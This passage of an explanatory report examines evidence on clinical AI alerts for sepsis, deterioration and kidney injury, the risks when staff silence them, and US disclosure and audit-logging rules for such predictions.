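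Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose in the CONCERN units. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed these transfers among the bad outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. Since deaths also fell, some of the extra transfers were probably timely. The extra transfers still take up beds, and Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, advised hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

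If the result holds up elsewhere, more patients could die when a hospital hides a number, even one that staff were never required to respond to. CONCERN depends on nurses' charting, so the warning could also weaken when a ward has too few staff to make extra checks, even if the software is unchanged.

Fewer patients also died with interruptive warnings in a randomized trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. An AI model analyzed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

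The New Jersey and electrocardiogram results show that a prediction can be useful without being especially accurate. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review that pooled independent tests of Epic's models. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.79, which is respectable but still allows many false alarms. The staff's response to an alert seems to matter at least as much as the model's accuracy.

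### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis needs quick treatment, so an early alert should help. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined the COMPOSER model at two emergency departments in San Diego. The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

COMPOSER alerted nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor. When a patient's data differed too much from the model's training data, it labelled the case "indeterminate" and did not predict sepsis. Earlier work by the same team found that this reduced false alarms by 75%. Each nurse got only 1.65 alerts a month on average. Nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and they closed only 5.9% without answering. Their responses stayed much the same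 over the five months.

Mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5% after the launch. The researchers estimated that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast accounted for trends, seasons and the mix of patients, and it may well be right.

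We can use these figures to estimate what patients might lose when an alert is silenced. At 235 alerts a month, nurses received about 1,120 during the study, or one life saved for every 51 alerts. The ends of the confidence interval give one life for every 28 alerts and one for every 320. These are averages, and overriding a particular alert could do no harm. If a nurse has examined the patient and correctly found no infection, the patient loses nothing when she dismisses the alert.

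Treatment improved in ways that could explain fewer deaths. The share of patients who received all the recommended early steps of sepsis care rose to 53.4%, against a forecast of 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the researchers' model predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose that answer and 14.5 hours if she chose "no infection suspected". Some of that gap must reflect how ill the patients looked, because nurses would call a doctor for the more obvious cases.

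Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients with little or no insurance. It did not change significantly at the other, which handles the most specialized cases. An alert can help more where staff are more likely to miss sepsis without it, though the researchers did not test this explanation. They also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

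Boussina and colleagues mention two small randomized studies of sepsis alerts. One, with 142 patients, found fewer deaths and shorter stays with a machine-learning alert. The other, at a single hospital, tested Epic's sepsis score and found that patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. Both results are encouraging, but small trials often exaggerate benefits, and hospitals differ too much for a result from one of them to establish whether sepsis alerts help patients in general.

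A much larger trial, published in 2024, used a simple rule instead of an AI model. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic sepsis alerts to 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, one group of wards at a time in random order, with about 60,000 patients. The rule was based on low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts. This is good evidence that sepsis alerts can work, but it doesn't show that a more complicated prediction would work better.

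Boussina and colleagues also cite a study of a sepsis model called TREWS, in which patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert. This difference may not be due to ignored alerts. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start, as in the intensive care study of overrides.

### Kidney alerts that changed care without helping patients

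Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have been tested in more randomized trials, with much less success. Most follow a rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. When an alert fires, doctors can stop drugs that damage the kidneys, correct the patient's fluids or call a specialist.

F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of these alerts at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* recounts that they assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days, the two groups did not differ on a combined measure of worsening kidney function, dialysis and death. Doctors did not call in more kidney specialists or prescribe fewer harmful drugs, so the alert seems to have failed at the first step of changing what doctors did.

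*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the alert combined with a care bundle, a set of recommended steps for doctors, in a randomized trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury more often and intervened more, but patients' kidneys did not recover any better. The alert may have come too late, since creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail, or the recommended steps may not work very well.

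Wilson's next trial, published in 2021, covered 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The alerts did not improve outcomes overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one.

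If the alert caused those extra deaths, silencing it at those two hospitals would have saved about one patient in 14. Wilson's team could not explain the difference. Doctors may have responded by giving too much fluid or stopping drugs that patients needed. The difference may also have been due to chance, because six hospitals give six opportunities for an odd result, and the other four did not show the same harm. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that an extra warning will do no harm.

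Wilson's group later tested a narrower alert that showed doctors which of a patient's current drugs might be harming the kidneys (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Doctors stopped the drugs somewhat more often, but the trial did not clearly show better outcomes.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not lower mortality. Patients with alerts were less likely to have their kidney injury worsen and were less exposed to one group of harmful painkillers, but they also had more dialysis. This could mean that doctors treated patients in time, or that they treated some who would have recovered without dialysis.

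Some patients may still benefit from the alerts. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of the Pennsylvania trial, which suggested that alerts help most when kidney injury develops slowly, as it often does in older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine. A hospital could keep the alert for these patients and suppress it for the rest, but that policy needs testing first, because patterns like this found in a failed trial often don't appear in later studies.

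### Why before-and-after studies can mislead

*Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* found lower mortality after a South American hospital introduced alerts for kidney injury. It suggests that part of the drop may have come from an increase in the number of patients whose injury stayed at the mildest stage. The alert may have kept those patients from getting worse, or the hospital may simply have found more mild cases.

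Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients and 20 of them die. It then introduces an alert, which finds another 50 patients with mild cases, two of whom would have died anyway. Now 22 of 150 diagnosed patients die, so mortality has fallen from 20% to about 15%, although the alert has not saved anyone.

The same thing could have happened to some extent in San Diego. Researchers often identify sepsis in records partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a sepsis alert prompts doctors to order both. The two emergency departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day after it. The increase may just reflect the season, since the later period ran from December to April. Patients were about equally ill in both periods, which is evidence against a large increase in mild cases. The New Jersey study is less vulnerable to this problem because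 the software was already computing the score before the change.

The table puts the mortality results on one scale. The New Jersey figure uses the adjusted odds ratio.

| Alert | Comparison | Patients counted | Change in deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Before and after | High-risk patients | 33 fewer |
| CONCERN | Randomized units | All patients | 4 fewer |
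| AI electrocardiogram | Randomized trial | All patients in the trial | 7 fewer |
| COMPOSER | Before and after, with a forecast | Patients with sepsis | 19 fewer |
| Kidney alert, two non-teaching hospitals | Randomized, subgroup | Patients with kidney injury | 70 more |

CONCERN's effect looks small here mainly because it is measured across every patient on the ward, most of whom were never in danger. Its relative benefit was the largest of the five.

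### Deaths after someone silenced a monitor alarm

The clearest individual cases involve bedside monitors. In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital after his heart rate fell over about 20 minutes and his heart stopped. Someone had turned off the crisis alarm on his monitor. The Boston Globe reported that backup warnings still sounded at the nurses' station and appeared on hallway signs, but that the nurses on duty could not recall hearing or seeing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing frequent alarms, had contributed to his death.

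In a 2013 safety alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events that hospitals had reported to it between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died. The commission listed alarms that someone had wrongly turned off as a factor 36 times, alarms that staff could not hear 25 times and wrong alarm settings 21 times. Some events had more than one factor. In 2011, the Boston Globe reported a separate count of 216 deaths linked to monitor alarms from 2005 to mid-2010, based on the Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems.

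We can't tell from these counts how dangerous it is to silence an alarm. Hospitals report such events to the commission voluntarily and are more likely to report a death than a near miss, so the share of deaths among reported events, four in five, can't be applied to all silenced alarms. Nobody knows how many alarms staff silenced safely in the same years. Many deaths also never reach a database, especially if no one realizes that an alarm was off, and some of the patients in the counts would have died even if a nurse had come at once.

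Silencing an AI prediction is probably less likely to kill a patient than silencing a cardiac monitor's alarm. A patient whose heart has stopped has minutes to live, while one with a rising deterioration score may have hours, during which a nurse or doctor has other chances to notice the decline. But a death is harder to trace to a silenced prediction. Investigators can find a monitor with its alarm switched off, whereas a patient who dies of sepsis two days after a suppressed alert may look like any other patient who died of sepsis.

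## What should an AI system disclose with its predictions, and does disclosure help?

Staff can't decide well whether to act on an alert unless they know what it is based on and how often similar alerts are right. The bedside clinician needs facts about the particular patient and score. The hospital needs to know how well the model works on its own patients, which a single alert can't show. The patient may need to know that a prediction was made and what it was.

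### One sepsis alert, built twice

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery at a hospital whose sepsis model sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 9. Her score rises from 5 to 12, and her nurse gets a pop-up. The pop-up's wording is also invented, but the accuracy figures come from the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham with a threshold of 9.

In the opaque version, the pop-up reads "High sepsis risk. Open sepsis orders?" The nurse can accept or dismiss it, but the only way to judge whether it is right is to examine the patient from scratch. The transparent version adds the information in the left column below.

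| What the alert shows | What the nurse can do with it |
|---|---|
| Score 12, up from 5 four hours ago; threshold 9 | See that the score is rising but is still close to the threshold |
| About 1 in 9 patients with this alert has sepsis | Treat the alert as a reason to check, not as a diagnosis |
| The model misses nearly 1 in 5 cases | Avoid taking a low score in another patient as an all-clear |
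| Heart rate 118, ten minutes ago | Take the pulse by hand, and consider pain or a loose sensor |
| White cell count 15, nine hours ago | Ask for a new count, since surgery alone can raise it |
| Lactate not measured | Ask the doctor whether to order this blood test, which helps show how severe an infection is |
| No separate test of the model on patients just after surgery | Rely more on the examination than on the score |

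If the patient's pulse drops after she gets a painkiller, the nurse has a specific reason to override the alert. If the patient is confused and her hands are cold, the nurse has a reason to call a doctor even though most of these alerts are false.

Disclosing missing data is important. A nurse who sees only a low score could take it as good news, even if the score is unreliable because there is no blood count yet. A label such as COMPOSER's "indeterminate" would help prevent that mistake.

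Choosing which probability the alert should show is harder. The Epic score only ranks patients, so the hospital has to look up what share of its past patients with similar scores had sepsis. An average over everyone above the threshold can mislead because it combines patients with different risks. At Mass General Brigham, 11% of patients who passed the lower threshold of 9 had sepsis, but the rate was 20% among those who also reached the higher threshold and about 5% among those who did not. The 5% comes from the roughly 24,500 alerts added by lowering the threshold to 9, of which only about 1,280 were true.

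About 3% of all patients there had sepsis, so a score that stays just above 9 means less than twice the average risk. The nurse can't know at the first alert how high the score will go, which is a good reason to show how it has changed over the past few hours and to update the probability as it changes.

### What the hospital needs to know

Before a hospital adopts a model, it needs to know which patients the developer tested it on, how the developer defined sepsis, and whether the test counted scores produced after doctors had started treatment. Differences of this kind caused the dispute between Epic and the Michigan researchers. The hospital also needs to know the time window, which greatly affected the results in Houston.

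A developer's results can't replace local ones, because the accuracy of the alerts and the best threshold vary between hospitals. For each type of unit, a hospital should measure the share of cases caught, the share of alerts that are true, the number of alerts per nurse, and how often the alert comes before treatment has begun. It should measure these with its snooze rules switched on, and again when the developer changes the model.

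Bedside staff can't check a model's performance themselves because each of them sees too few alerts. A nurse who gets two alerts a month, one in nine of them true, will see a true one about every four and a half months. That nurse would need years to notice that the model does badly in, say, patients with kidney disease, but the hospital could find this out in an afternoon from a year of stored scores.

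### What to tell patients

A hospital can tell all its patients that it uses prediction models, or it can tell a particular patient what a model predicts about them. Telling all patients that models are in use takes little effort and is hard to object to.

One reason to tell patients and their families about alerts is that they know things the model doesn't. A daughter may know that her mother is never this confused, or that her pulse is always fast. A patient who knows about an alert can also ask for a check if staff have dismissed it. But if only one alert in nine is true, a hospital that passed on every alert would frighten eight patients for each one it correctly warned. It seems better for staff to examine the patient first, then explain the prediction if it affects the patient's care. For instance, they could say they are taking blood because the software flagged the patient's vital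 signs.

Some hospitals may prefer not to tell patients about an AI model because they expect patients to distrust it. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, note that people are often reluctant to trust automated systems and that some patient groups may be especially distrustful. The hospitals' worry is reasonable, but patients who learn about the model later, perhaps after something has gone wrong, may well trust the hospital even less.

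### Do explanations protect clinicians from a bad model?

Developers often try to make a model transparent by showing which features of a case influenced its prediction most. They hope clinicians will follow predictions that are based on good reasons and reject those that aren't.

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a randomized experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Six of the cases came with AI predictions. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions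 and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias.

Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. It was 11.3 points lower with the biased model, and explanations did not prevent this drop. If the overall effect were an average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of prediction occurred, AI would reduce accuracy once more than about 28% of predictions were biased.

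*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations did show the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have noticed this, or may have noticed it without realizing that it made the prediction worthless. They may also have trusted the model more because it came with an explanation. We can't tell which from the result. Sarah Jabbour, the lead researcher, concluded that clinicians need better explanations, in a form they can understand.

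The experiment used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine the patient, as a nurse with a sepsis alert can. It also tested only one kind of disclosure. A warning that a model is unreliable in patients over 80 might work better than a display of what influenced the model's prediction, because the clinician would not have to work out what was wrong. But someone has to discover the fault before the warning can be added to the alert. Explanations at the bedside therefore seem a poor last defence against a biased model, and the hospital's own testing seems more important.

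### Does disclosure add to the overload?

Critics of transparent alerts can point out that clinicians already have too much to read. Some of the Australian junior doctors were dismissing alerts without reading them, and longer messages could make this more common.

The extra reading time is probably not the main problem. If the transparent alert takes 30 seconds longer to read and one alert in nine is true, staff spend about four and a half extra minutes reading for each case of sepsis they find, much less than they spend examining the eight patients who don't have it. But the alert may come while a nurse is preparing another patient's drugs, and the interruption may do more harm than the extra reading time.

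Some details also save work, because a nurse who sees that a pulse reading set off the alert can check the pulse first. The study of painkiller alerts suggests that clinicians use a relevant fact about the patient, in that case earlier use of the drug, to distinguish between alerts.

The best answer to the objection is to put less on the first screen. It could show what might change the nurse's next step, such as the score, the chance of sepsis, the main inputs and any missing test. The developer's validation results and the description of the training data could go behind a link, where the hospital's reviewers would read them. The drawback is that busy people seldom open links. A hospital could test whether the longer version helps by assigning it to some wards at random and comparing how often staff act on true alerts. It should not rely on which version staff say they prefer.

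### The FDA's guidance of January 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers disclosure. In the United States, two federal bodies have separate rules that bear on it. One is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion.

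One of the law's conditions is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The opaque sepsis alert would fail this condition because it gives the nurse nothing to review, while the transparent one comes much closer to meeting it. The condition gives developers a commercial reason to disclose, since software that is not a device is exempt from the FDA's device requirements.

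The FDA's approach is to treat software for time-critical decisions as a device even if it discloses a great deal, because a clinician who has to act at once may have no time to review the basis of a recommendation. A warning that a patient may be developing a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is an obvious candidate. This approach seems sensible given the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. If a clinician can't be expected to catch a model's mistakes in time, someone should test the model before clinicians use it.

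The exclusion is for software that supports health professionals. FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. A developer who sent predictions to patients' phones could therefore face device requirements that would not apply to a display for doctors.

### The rise and fall of the model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, so ONC's rules reach almost every hospital through its software supplier.

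In January 2024, ONC published a final rule, HTI-1, which set disclosure duties for decision support. It distinguished "predictive" tools, which derive relationships from training data, from "evidence-based" ones, such as an alert that follows a fixed rule about blood pressure. Developers had until December 31, 2024 to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about each tool they supplied. ONC also called the requirements for predictive tools the "AI model card".

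HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists much of the content:

- who developed the tool, who paid for it, and when the developer released and revised it
- what the tool produces, what it is for, and which uses fall outside its scope
- which data the developer used to train and test it
- whether it uses demographic data, social circumstances or assessments of health status

Users had to be able to read this in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. In a letter to ONC, California Attorney General (2026) likened the model card to a nutrition label, and ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

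A model card would have helped fill in the last row of the nurse's table, which covers the model's known limits, and answer much of what a hospital asks before adopting a model. It could not have shown how old this patient's white cell count was, or how often alerts on this ward are true. The disclosure duties also covered only tools that came with certified software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a developer of record software had to provide the attributes for any predictive tool it supplied, even if another company had built it. A model that a hospital built or bought separately could fall outside the rule.

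### Why the government removed it

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management duties, mainly on the grounds that nobody seemed to use the information. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for it. Users had been able to read the attributes for almost a year, but ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that disclosure had led a hospital to drop a bad model or test a model on its own patients.

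When ONC adopted the HTI-1 rule, it estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later wrote that such benefits had not appeared and that it had been wrong about the value of the disclosed information.

Developers also complained that the rule bound them but not the many other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC accepted that its legal powers were too limited to treat them all alike. It also argued that removing the disclosure duties would comply with President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which called for a review of actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the duties more than six months before that earlier order.

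The argument from lack of use is weaker than it looks, because a hospital committee that reads a model card and decides against a product has little reason to publish the fact, and less than a year is a short time for research on patient care. If nurses ignored model cards, that is unsurprising, since the cards were more useful to the people choosing the software. But ONC is right that supporters had no evidence of benefit. Hospitals found the best-known faults of the first Epic sepsis model by testing it on their own patients, and a model card can encourage such testing but can't replace it.

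The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the existing decision support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups objected that, without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would fall on them. This objection seems sound, because a developer can describe a model once for all its customers. Otherwise, hundreds of hospitals would each have to ask for that information, and a small hospital may have nobody who knows what to ask for.

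ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, effective December 28, 2026. ONC dropped many of its other proposals and removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. It kept the decision support criterion but removed the source attributes for both kinds of tool and the risk management duties for predictive tools. Legal 500 notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, though it is unclear whether that rule would add transparency duties.

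Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their software agreements, since many of the capabilities ONC removed will now depend on contracts and market expectations. Commenters had warned that these could return as paid extras. ONC replied that customers were probably paying for them already and might now see the price separately. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices. National Law Review adds that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

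### Does the record of users' feedback survive?

HTI-1 also required certified software to let users comment on an alert and to let selected staff export the comments. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) specifies that the export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback they gave, the date and the location. A hospital could use the export to find out that one ward dismisses a certain alert every night, or that doctors keep giving the same reason for an override.

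HTI-5 keeps this feedback function under a new provision number, but only for evidence-based tools. The function never applied to AI predictions. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a presentation of the original proposal, included feedback on every kind of decision support. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* explains that the final version of HTI-1 limited the requirement to evidence-based tools.

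| Duty on developers of certified software | Proposal, 2023 | HTI-1, 2024 | HTI-5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose source attributes of predictive tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manage the risks of predictive tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let users record and export feedback on evidence-based alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let users record and export feedback on AI predictions | Yes | No | No |

The feedback requirement would apply to the Saudi hospitals' rule-based sepsis alert if a US hospital used it in certified software. It would not apply to the Epic sepsis model, which is odd because that model is harder for a nurse to check and a hospital has more to learn from the reasons for dismissing its alerts.

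Software suppliers may offer the function for AI alerts anyway. In 2019, the pop-up at Saint Louis University Hospital already prompted clinicians to choose a reason. But a hospital that wants to be sure of getting these records has to write them into its contract. It should also ask for the score and threshold, which aren't on the federal list of required fields. Without them, an audit log can't show how high a patient's score was when someone dismissed the alert.

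## Why does transparency make predictions harder to suppress?

If a prediction leaves no trace, nobody can ask who suppressed it or why. The argument that transparency makes suppression harder has four premises:

1. The software records each prediction before anyone can react to it.
2. The person who silences the alert cannot edit that record.
3. The record gives the person's name and reason.
4. Someone with an interest in finding suppressed predictions reads the record.

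If all four conditions hold, other people can discover a suppressed prediction, and whoever suppressed it will have to explain why. People should then suppress fewer predictions for bad reasons. They may still silence many for good reasons, such as when the patient is already on antibiotics.

A reviewer may need to check only a small sample of the log. Suppose they examine a random 2% of the high scores that nobody acted on. If a nurse wrongly overrides one alert, the reviewer has a 2% chance of finding it. If a manager's new filter wrongly hides 50 alerts, the chance of finding at least one is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and with 500 it is almost certain. A log should therefore deter large-scale suppression more than single overrides, which seems appropriate because a filter can affect far more patients than one nurse can. But sampling only works if the log includes the hidden scores and the reviewer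 can recognize a bad decision.

### One patient's log

Take the invented 71-year-old patient whose sepsis score rose from 5 to 12 after bowel surgery. With a full audit log, her hospital might have these entries:

| Time | Entry | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Model computes a score of 5; threshold 9; no alert | The model was running, and she was below the threshold |
| 06:10 | Score 12; pulse 118, white cell count nine hours old, no lactate | Which data produced the score |
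| 06:10 | Software alerts Nurse A, who opens the message at 06:14 | The alert reached someone within four minutes |
| 06:16 | Nurse A overrides: "Pain after surgery. Gave painkiller, will recheck pulse" | Who silenced the alert, and why |
| 06:16 | Six-hour snooze begins, under a rule that Dr B approved in March | Who is responsible for any later silence |
| 07:05 | Nurse A enters a pulse of 96 | The nurse did recheck, and the result fitted the reason |
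| 09:40 | Score 17; the snooze holds back the alert | Staff did not get the second warning |
| 11:30 | Dr C examines the patient and orders antibiotics | Treatment came almost two hours after the hidden warning |
| Three weeks later | Reviewer D opens these entries | Someone has read the log |

Nurse A's override looks reasonable. The delay came from the snooze, which hid a much higher score. If the log contained only overrides, Reviewer D would see that a nurse had dismissed a sepsis alert for a patient who needed antibiotics, and might blame the nurse. The log therefore has to include scores that produced no message, and name the person who approved a rule as well as the person who dismissed an alert.

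The software also has to record the score before it applies the threshold and the snooze, or a filter could remove a prediction before it reaches the log. The software can let users add entries but not delete them, so that Nurse A could correct a mistake by adding a new entry and the original would stay visible. It can also give each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches those that follow. An administrator could still replace the whole log, which is a good reason to keep a copy outside the department.

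Many hospitals probably fall well short of this. Tandem Health's *How CDS output gets documented in clinical records* says that once a clinician has acknowledged an alert, the patient's record usually contains no trace of it. This is only an impression, since Tandem gives no count, and the company sells documentation software. It recommends recording the alert, its time and advice, the software version, the clinician's response and the reason for any override. These records would begin only when an alert fires, so they would omit the score of 17 at 09:40.

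### Why would anyone suppress a prediction?

Workload is the best-documented motive for suppressing predictions, and often a good one. RWJBarnabas narrowed its deterioration alerts because the system was too sensitive, and its patients still seem to have benefited. Logging can add to the workload. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on patients' images, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false positive. This slows them down and could make them want the software to flag less.

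Fear of liability is another motive for suppressing predictions, because a recorded warning can become evidence against the person who dismissed it. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some attendees at a European radiology congress worried that others could use their disagreements with AI against them. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a paper on AI predictions of suicide, notes that a reliable prediction may make a suicide a foreseeable risk. A hospital's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to run the model at all. Although it is easy to find people who fear liability, it is harder to show that a hospital suppressed predictions because of it.

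The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep deterioration scores, though it matters more for images. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* warns that AI results can take up a lot of space in an image archive. A deterioration score is only a number with a few dozen inputs. A 500-bed hospital that computed one for every patient every 15 minutes would produce about 17.5 million a year. At one kilobyte each, they would fit on a cheap memory stick. Acting on predictions is the larger expense, because it takes nurses' time and intensive care beds.

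Quality scores are a plausible motive for suppressing alerts, but this motive has the least evidence and is inferred rather than documented. If a regulator or insurer judges a hospital by how quickly it treats sepsis, an ignored alert gives an early time from which to measure the delay, so the hospital would look better without that record.

### Ways around the log

A hospital that wants to suppress predictions can still do so by making one of the premises false.

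The simplest way to suppress predictions is to raise the alert threshold. This removes true alerts along with false ones, which may be a sensible trade, and nobody has to override an alert to do it. A log exposes the change only if it includes the scores below the new threshold, who raised the threshold, and why.

A hospital can also decline to store the outputs. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* expects practices to have a policy on how long they keep AI results and when they purge them, but it leaves the details to them. A practice that deletes everything after a week could therefore be following its own policy. A gap in the records may look suspicious in court, but only if someone knows that a prediction was made.

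Honest logging gives hospitals an incentive not to run a model at all, because the log produces evidence of their own failures and a hospital without a model has nothing to log. In the UK, regulations in force since October 2024 require providers to keep a list of the software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Such a list can show that a hospital installed a model and neglected it, but not that it decided against one. The hospital would have to record that decision and the reasons for it separately.

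The most likely failure is probably that nobody reads the log. ONC removed its model card partly because it had no evidence that anyone used it, and an audit log that nobody reads would be no more useful. The American College of Radiology says only that practices "may" monitor how often users override AI results. The Royal College of Radiologists in the UK goes further in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), advising departments to track how often staff and AI disagree, assess the clinical effects, and name a person who reports regularly to the clinical director.

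Such a reader needs to look for patterns of disagreement. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist quoted by Carey, said that if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI has a problem, whereas a radiologist who disagrees alone may be the problem. He estimated that radiologists see discrepancies in up to 5–10% of reports but very few people publish them, so AI looks safer than it is.

A clinical director might also prefer not to find problems, because the director answers for the department's results and may have approved the threshold in question. Having someone outside the department read a sample too would be safer. The Royal College of Radiologists has called for a single national monitoring system through which clinicians could easily flag errors. Such a system would put at least some of the evidence beyond a hospital's control.

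### Should hospitals keep the AI findings that radiologists reject?

Radiologists have argued about records of rejected predictions for more than 20 years. Safdar, writing for the American College of Radiology, expects the same questions to arise over predictions of sepsis and deterioration, and expects those questions to reach the courts eventually.

The argument began with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Many radiologists looked at the marks, wrote their reports and threw the marks away. An engineer at R2 Technology, a CAD supplier, told AuntMinnie (2005) that he believed users had discarded more than 8 million sets of results.

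Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, defended the practice, arguing that radiologists who had signed a report saying they had used CAD had no obligation to keep the marks unless the law or professional standards changed. He also thought a jury would assume that the radiologist had erred if the software had marked the spot where cancer later developed. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, added that the marks were not fully reproducible. The software might mark a tiny spot on only one of several runs, and a radiologist who had kept that printout could not prove years later that most runs would have left the spot unmarked.

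Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had served as an expert witness, recommended keeping the software's marks. He thought a missing record would suggest that the radiologist was hiding something, while a saved one might show that the software had missed the cancer too. The defence used such a miss in an Ohio case, Gray v. Fairview General Hospital. Its expert ran CAD on the disputed mammogram, and the software did not mark the cancer that the radiologists were accused of missing. The jury found that the plaintiffs had not proved negligence, though nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced the verdict.

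The case for keeping the findings seems stronger, especially for scores. Greeson's objection is a good one for film that has to be rescanned, but a hospital can reproduce a score if it has saved the inputs and the model version. Berlin's point about the law explains why radiologists were free to discard the marks, but it doesn't show that discarding them was better for patients. If nobody keeps rejected findings, the hospital can't learn how often the rejections were wrong.

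A finding can be kept without being shown to everyone. Health Imaging describes a proposal for a central archive that would store all AI results and log radiologists' interactions with them, with narrower access for clinical use. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, suggests that trainees should be able to read an image with the AI marks switched off and reveal them afterwards.

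### Do compulsory records encourage defensive care?

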